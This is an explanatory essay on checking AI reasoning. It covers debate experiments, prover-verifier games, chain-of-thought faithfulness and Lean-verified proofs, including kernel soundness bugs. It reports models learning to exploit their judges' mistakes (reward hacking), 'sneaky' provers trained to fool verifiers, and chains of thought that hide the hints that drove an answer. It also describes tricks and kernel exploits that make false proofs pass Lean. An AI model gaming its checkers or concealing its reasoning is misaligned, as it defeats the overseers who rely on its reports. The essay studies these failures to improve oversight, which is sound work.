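In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. This suggests a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. It works because people know some things that the model doesn't, so the benefit shrinks as models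 learn more.

The broader evidence fits this explanation. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better.

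These comparisons are a strict test, because a team can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. They also cover only one way to use a human check, in which the person makes the final decision.

### Debate before a less informed judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed helping the judge by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

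*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing from a single adviser (called consultancy) and 60% with no help. Language model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. The model judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

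This setup suits debate unusually well because the judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could supply in quotations that a program had checked. A reader who has a complete mathematical argument but can't follow it lacks understanding instead.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics on claims about COVID-19 on which people already had opinions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser strongly influenced participants whether it argued for the truth or against it. Participants who were initially wrong ended up right 75% of the time when it argued for the truth, while those who were initially right stayed right only 49% of the time when it argued against their answer.

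*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in which the debaters had no hidden source text. The trial tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

| Help given to human judges | Right before | Right after |
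|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Voting did better, while discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so most would still have needed another check.

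Reading debates helped some model judges and hurt others. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had three copies of one model discuss a debate. Outnumbered copies abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, outnumbered judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion seems to help more when the judges don't all share the same weaknesses.

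Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues' finding that, when the debaters have no private information, debate helps only if they are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger relative to its supervisor.

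### Debate as a training method

Debate might also prevent a model from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy began to fall. The model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as the models trained by Wen and colleagues had learned to exploit people's.

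The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution. If the solver's reward was r, the critic received 1 − r, so it gained by exposing mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

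The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments, it won nearly every time by writing longer and longer criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. The judge was always a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that debate training would protect human judges in the same way.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

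Developers can also reward solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to judge in a limited time. Their remedy was to train it against a smaller model, in repeated rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
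2. A larger model learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again, on solutions from all the rounds so far, and the next round begins.

Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution (*completeness*) and reject every wrong solution from any model of the same type (*soundness*).

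Only language models served as verifiers in training, but the effects carried over to people. Over successive rounds, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The method can make an honest model easier to check, but it also produces one that hides mistakes better. The transfer to people suggests that they and small models tend to miss similar mistakes.

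Training a model to write checkable solutions as well as correct ones reduced its accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model trained for both goals reached about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoided this loss of accuracy, the *legibility tax*, by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. With small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained for both goals.

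The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong. To prevent it from making wrong answers more convincing, the researchers lowered its reward as the verifier became more confident in a mistaken solution. They used known answers to apply this penalty, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

A translated solution is a new argument for an answer that another model has already reached. The argument may be valid, but it does not record how the solver found the answer. An ordinary chain of thought can differ from the model's actual computation in the same way, so checking whether the text is a good argument is separate from checking whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

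*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) reviews experiments on whether chains of thought are *faithful*, meaning they accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Some experiments put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the question. Models often adopted the suggested answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, the correct option in the example questions was always in the same position. Older models then favoured that position but never gave it as a reason, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

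Written reasoning can also contain errors when the final answer is right. In one of the review's examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without noting the change. A reader who followed the steps literally would get the wrong result, but the model's final answer is right, so it must have used something other than the written calculation.

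Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes evidence that some of the reasoning text models write hardly affects their answers. In one study of open models, 30% to 60% of the written steps had little effect on answers to mathematics questions. Another study found that strings of dots could sometimes replace readable reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce a model's accuracy on a formal task. Kambhampati suggests that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, helping the model find an answer even if the text's literal meaning isn't an argument for that answer.

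Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and he attributes some earlier negative results to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Researchers on both sides accept that findings from small open models may not apply to the strongest ones. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. For its proof on the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

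A mathematician who checks every step of a proof has verified the theorem, however the model found the proof. Whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer matters more when a reader uses it to predict what the model will do next. Suppose a medical model recommends a drug and cites the patient's blood pressure, but actually chose the drug because it came first in a list. The justification and the recommendation may both be medically sound. But a doctor who approves the recommendation has learned little about whether the next one will be right, because a different drug may come first in the next list.

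Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether the stated reasons influence the answer, since reading alone can't establish this. A researcher can, for example, change a step in the chain of thought and see whether the conclusion changes. Yet in their sample of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, about a quarter treated the text as a way to interpret the model.

### Errors in human reference work

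People also make mistakes in the material that researchers use to judge AI. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) checked 386 logical derivations that people wrote for the P-FOLIO dataset. Each step names the premises or earlier steps that are supposed to support it. A language model translated the steps into formal logic, and a solver tested whether each one followed from its stated support.

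Only 202 of the 386 derivations (52.3%) passed every check. Of the 1,305 steps that the solver tested, 230 didn't follow from the support their writers had cited. But 191 of these did follow from the full set of premises, so the writer had usually reached a legitimate conclusion and left out part of the reason. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand and found 21 errors in human reasoning, 11 in the automatic translation and 7 in the dataset's own formulas.

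One of the human errors shows how easily a faulty step can look right. The premise was that a song was not both classical music and from the twelfth century, and the writer concluded that it was neither. But a modern classical piece would satisfy the premise and contradict the conclusion.

The dataset's published formulas had more flaws than the derivations. Before starting, Ansari and Liza excluded 354 of 763 problems because the formulas for the premises didn't support the official answer. Many of these mismatches came from inconsistent names or missing symbols. If a model's output differs from such a reference, the reference may be wrong.

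Another weakness affects how people judge a whole text. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied labels people gave to AI-written summaries of documents. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. The researchers had five language models judge each sentence separately, then tested whether people's labels were closer to this rule or to the average of the sentence scores.

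On two of the four datasets, the average matched people's labels better for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The researchers also reviewed a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unsupported. So the models had found mistakes that people missed, and a person could confirm them when checking one sentence at a time.

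This study did not cover chains of thought, but the same habit would do harm there, because one bad step can invalidate an argument. If each step in a 30-step argument independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 74% chance of being free of errors. A reader who approves arguments that are mostly right would approve nearly all such arguments, including most of the flawed ones.

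### What a weak reader can add

People who are less accurate than a model can still provide evidence about whether its answers are right. The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues were less accurate than the model, but by the counts in the table above, the model's answer was right about 80% of the time when the participant agreed with it and 59% when the participant disagreed.

The model was right on 59% of the answers that participants rejected, so overruling it whenever they disagreed made the results worse. Disagreement is more useful as a reason to check an answer again. If an expert who is always right had checked only the roughly 175 rejected answers (23% of the total), the expert would have corrected 72 mistakes and raised accuracy from 75% to about 84%. Checking the same number of answers chosen at random would have corrected about 44 mistakes and raised accuracy to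 about 81%.

Some of this benefit didn't require a person. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer when the participant asked, so running it several times might also have revealed the doubt. But in 40 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

The strongest argument for keeping human readers is that their mistakes differ from a machine's, but the size of that difference varies. Someone who knows no chemistry has little to add when checking a chemistry answer, and Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions designed to fool small models also fooled people.

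Training on human approval makes the overlap worse because it removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. A later reader's approval is then weaker evidence. Hiring different people for the final review may not solve this. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users became better at misleading a separate group of people who judged its answers. A different kind of check can still work. The official programming tests, about 34 per problem, exposed faulty programs that had passed every test the students wrote.

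## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

Tests can expose a fault that a reader missed, but they can't show that no faults remain. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check it without relying on a reader's judgement. Machine-checked proofs are the strongest case for trusting AI reasoning that nobody has read. People still have to check some things, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

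### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces it with the theorem that 2 = 2. Its author writes the statement, `2 = 2`, and then a proof. An author who hasn't found a proof yet can write `sorry` instead, a placeholder that stands in for a proof of anything. Lean then processes the proof in stages:

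1. The author, who may be a person or an AI, writes the proof as a series of commands, such as "use induction on n".
2. A part of Lean called the *elaborator* expands the commands into a complete proof, in which every step applies a rule of logic, an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem.
3. The *kernel*, a much smaller program, goes through the complete proof. It accepts the theorem only if every step follows the rules and the result is exactly the statement.

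In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that each expression in it has the right type.

If the AI makes a mistake or the elaborator has a bug, the kernel should reject the resulting faulty proof, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. The software engineer Adam Langley concludes in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that, in principle, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains.

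Most Lean proofs also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any of which a new proof can cite. Hales also addresses the worry that Lean's logic is less secure than the set theory most mathematicians use. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a logic of this kind, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some additional axioms.

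Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing formal proofs. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years. *Autoformalisation*, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, has reduced this labour. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use Lean to check their own papers.

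### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 290 of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded with *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, which lists four questions to ask about such code:

- Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
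- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

For many of OpenAI's papers, people had not yet answered all four questions, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect bad news. Three of the papers had already been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, but with so few retractions, that could easily be chance.

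### Does the formal statement mean what it should?

Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The actual theorem is about positive integers.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel would reject any attempt to prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author had remembered to exclude zero but accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 3. The statement would then be true and much easier to prove, since it follows from the case of cubes, which mathematicians settled long before Andrew Wiles proved the full theorem in the 1990s. Lean would accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that most exponents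 were missing.

In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. So the code could verify the main result of at most about 252 papers, or 35% of the release.

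A Lean expert can usually judge a short statement at a glance, but some statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, took over 10,000 lines of code just to state. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Most of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 exceptions outside the theorem's infinite families, have no definition in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of these groups carefully.

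Buzzard considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is a reasonable argument from coherence, but it rules out only some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if the list contained an extra entry, or a definition so loose that it covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would only be weaker and could still be proved.

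AI translators often get statements wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 19% of an AI's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning. One of its examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If a translation omits the requirement that the set is non-empty, it is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. If a translation reverses the order of "for every" and "there exists", it becomes the claim that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y.

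The statement being translated may also be wrong. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) collected 227 statements from university textbooks to test AI translators and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost their context during extraction. A faithful translation of a false statement has no proof, so an AI that aims only for code with a complete proof has a reason to change the statement.

The largest dispute over translated statements concerns Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the code and disagreed. Meta reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked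 at the algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had succeeded only with results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AIs.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Once the statement is right, software can do most of the remaining checking, given enough computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that computer. He ran the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files.

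People still need to check which axioms a proof depends on, because a proof can compile while assuming what it is supposed to prove. It might contain a `sorry` placeholder or a convenient extra axiom. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and most of mathematics needs only three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits (2026), presents a tiny nonsensical "proof" that Lean marked as checked. It exploited an error in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text, and depended on an extra axiom that the command reveals.

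Other tricks don't show up in the list of axioms. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny files that all compile, one honest and six deceptive. Five of the deceptive files seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the sixth presents 1 as a prime number.

| Trick | Number of files | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra axiom or a placeholder | 2 | Listing the axioms |
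| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running a kernel on the finished proof |
| A misleading definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and definitions |

A file could, for example, redefine the plus sign so that "2 + 2 = 5" is a true statement about a different operation. A kernel would accept the proof because it is valid. Lean's reference manual advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and to check them with a tool called *comparator*. The user supplies a trusted version of the statement, and comparator confirms that the submitted code proves that statement using only permitted axioms. Comparator can't detect mistakes in the trusted version.

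The AI-written website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems in other files now depended on an axiom that the site had said they didn't need. After repairs, all 26 files passed six kernel checks. The most common problem was in the site's ordinary English, where thirteen statements claimed more than the Lean files proved.

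### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is also a program, and it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independently written kernel.

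In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, explains a bug in how Lean's kernel handled types that contain themselves inside another type. For example, we can define a tree as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. To process this definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a new auxiliary type. Some containers, unlike lists, also carry a label that their contents never mention. The kernel dropped these labels when it created the auxiliary type, without first checking that they were well formed. Someone who hid a malformed expression in a label could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement.

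The elaborator would normally have caught the malformed expression, but a program can bypass it and send definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects the suggestion that Lean should block such programs. An attacker could write directly to Lean's files or memory instead, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short contradiction and reported the bug on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

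Nanoda did check the labels. But the copy that ran on Kumar's code was a week old and had an unrelated bug affecting expressions that extract one part of a larger object. This version wrongly accepted the expression hidden in the disproof. To pass both checkers, the disproof had to exploit a separate mistake in each. Another developer had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report.

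### What independent checkers add

The logician Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on additional checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives a partial answer. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for other mistakes. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from false theorems that somebody had announced, but they show that the two programs usually fail in different places. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had closely copied the relevant part of the design,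 so its agreement with the kernel added no evidence on that point.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Lean's developers began distributing four additional kernels with Lean. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that the theorems it accepts can't contradict one another. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and some such assumption is unavoidable because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

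A proof about con-leche's code doesn't cover the compiler, the software that turns the code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Both programs could accept a false theorem only if their compilers or supporting software had matching faults, or if something the programs share were wrong.

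In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says people checking the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis turned to con-leche. He says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The size of Lean projects may soon be a more ordinary problem. De Moura mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, and says the current way of running outside checkers won't work at that scale.

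### Does a Lean proof show that the written proof is right?

AI companies often publish a formal proof together with a paper in ordinary mathematical language. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the kernel has checked only the formal theorem, not the paper.

People call two different tasks autoformalisation. In one, somebody has already translated a theorem's statement correctly, and the AI has to produce a formal proof, using the written proof as a guide. In the other, the AI has to translate a whole text faithfully, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments. An AI can find a formal proof without translating the written one, by drafting code, asking Lean to check it, and revising it until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has a mistake, this procedure favours finding a different proof.

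They demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers supplied a written proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, while the original expression is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

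Bastounis and colleagues' main example is a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that some intermediate results differ.

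One result in the paper controls the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, so it doesn't establish the paper's claim. The difference arises because the paper's proof sums 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid, while the Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power. Both sums are finite, so the paper's claim is probably right. The paper and the Lean code also differ on an estimate involving pressure, in both the result and the method of proof.

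Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other paper, even though the formal theorem is correct. They don't say that the paper contains an error. The review matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse a result from the middle of the paper than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The mathematician can rely on the Lean version of the result but would need to check the paper's stronger version separately.

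### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because a text may refer to something that doesn't exist.

Suppose a textbook describes a long list of equations, each with an unknown n and several other unknowns, all natural numbers. The author picks one equation, defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. If the equation is x + y = n, every n has a solution, such as x = n and y = 0, so neither N nor r exists.

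A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in such a case. An AI might instead use a standard Lean function that returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. N would then be 0 and r would be 1, and Lean would accept the theorem even though the code had changed the meaning of the definition.

To avoid this in general, a translator would have to determine whether N exists for any given equation. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this once the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n. Even a program that could predict whether any given program will ever stop (the *halting problem*) would fail, because N exists if, for some n, no combination of the other unknowns solves the equation. A program may have to search forever through the values of n and, for each one, through the combinations. Definitions with more alternations of "there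 is" and "for every" are harder still, with no upper limit. This is what they mean when they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

The theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on ordinary practice than that description suggests. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every possible text, but not one that sometimes declines to answer. Such a translator could require a proof that N exists before using it, and leave the passage untranslated if it couldn't find one. It would miss some legitimate passages, but it wouldn't invent a value for N. Human translators have no known way around the limit either, and textbook writers usually explain why the objects they define exist. We need experiments to find out how often AI translators go wrong on ordinary mathematics.

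There is also evidence that autoformalisation can find mistakes in written proofs instead of hiding them. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of many published papers, including one by the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger. Zeilberger (2026) reported that the formalisation had identified a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The referees had missed the error, probably because they read the passage quickly and the lemma itself was true. An AI that silently repaired the step would have produced an equally valid Lean proof, so the benefit depends on asking the AI to report discrepancies as well as write code that compiles.

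A similar requirement applies to checking a model's chain of thought. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems faithfully translate individual reasoning steps into Lean, including invalid ones. The translation of an invalid step must preserve the error, or Lean can't expose it.

### Verified software

Programs can have proofs as well. The statement to be proved is then a *specification*, a precise description of what the program must or must not do, rather than a theorem from a paper. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious. Langley cites the developers of seL4, a verified operating system core, who spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program.

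Langley argues that AI models could now automate much of this work. But even a proof that takes little effort to produce guarantees only what its specification states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error might cover only inputs up to a set size, and only when the program does one thing at a time.

This is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary testing, since it covers every input in that range. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or what happens when the program does several things at once. It also doesn't show that the program gives the right answers, because a program can return a wrong result without a memory error. Each of these further guarantees would need its own specification and proof.

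The specification also assumes that the software underneath works. *who watches the watchers*, a 2026 post on kirancodes.me, reports that Claude searched for faults in a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean with proofs of correctness. Claude found none in the code that the proofs covered, but found two elsewhere.

One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses as it runs. To read part of a file, the runtime reserves space for the data plus 24 bytes for its own records. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as the largest size the computer can represent. Adding 24 to that number makes it wrap around, like a car's odometer, to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. The proofs about zlib assumed that the runtime would handle this correctly.

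The other fault was in a part of the library that had no specification, and it let an attacker make the program unusable. A proof can rule out that kind of attack only if someone has specified that the program must withstand it.

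## Is a correct result enough if nobody understands it?

A proof assistant can show that a theorem is true without anyone knowing why. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about whether that is enough since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to more than a thousand configurations, and a program checked them all, which nobody could have done by hand.

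### Surveyable proofs and trusted machines

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can follow and check the whole argument. Nobody had done this for the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. Mathematicians accepted it partly because computers had a good record, and Tymoczko concluded that this brought an empirical element into mathematics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form and is better only because we have evidence that computers work.

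Tymoczko's argument is about the kind of evidence mathematicians had, not how strong it was. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four color theorem that was checked by the kernel of the proof assistant Coq. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, points out that people then no longer had to trust special-purpose code. This made the theorem more secure, but its proof was still too long to survey.

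Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make mathematical knowledge empirical. If a message is intelligible and presented as true, its intelligibility is a sign that it comes from a rational source, and rational sources tend to present truths. The recipient may therefore accept it unless there is a reason for doubt. Burge applied this to computers as well as people, so a person could know a theorem from a computer's output without first studying the computer's track record. Language models do give a reason for doubt, because they can write true and false arguments equally fluently, but a Lean certificate removes most of that doubt.

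Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process. Mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work, and come to believe the theorems that survive. The three argued that a long mechanical proof that a program works could not earn the same confidence, because nobody wants to read it and so it never goes through this process. Their account describes well how mathematicians traditionally came to trust theorems, but their prediction about machine-checked proofs has failed, since many mathematicians now believe theorems whose proofs they know only from a certificate.

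### Could an unread proof be wrong?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, renew the argument in response to OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers. Their first objection is that a formal statement may not capture the intended problem. In 1750 Leonhard Euler proved that a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula holds. But a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that excluded such cases.

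The risk is real, but DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal checking will never show an interesting theorem to be free of problems. Before the AI proof existed, mathematicians had already dealt with a problem of this kind in a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there because Lean's functions need a value everywhere. According to Fukui, two mathematicians noticed that if this arbitrary value were zero, an early version of the formal statement would be false for a trivial reason. Others showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

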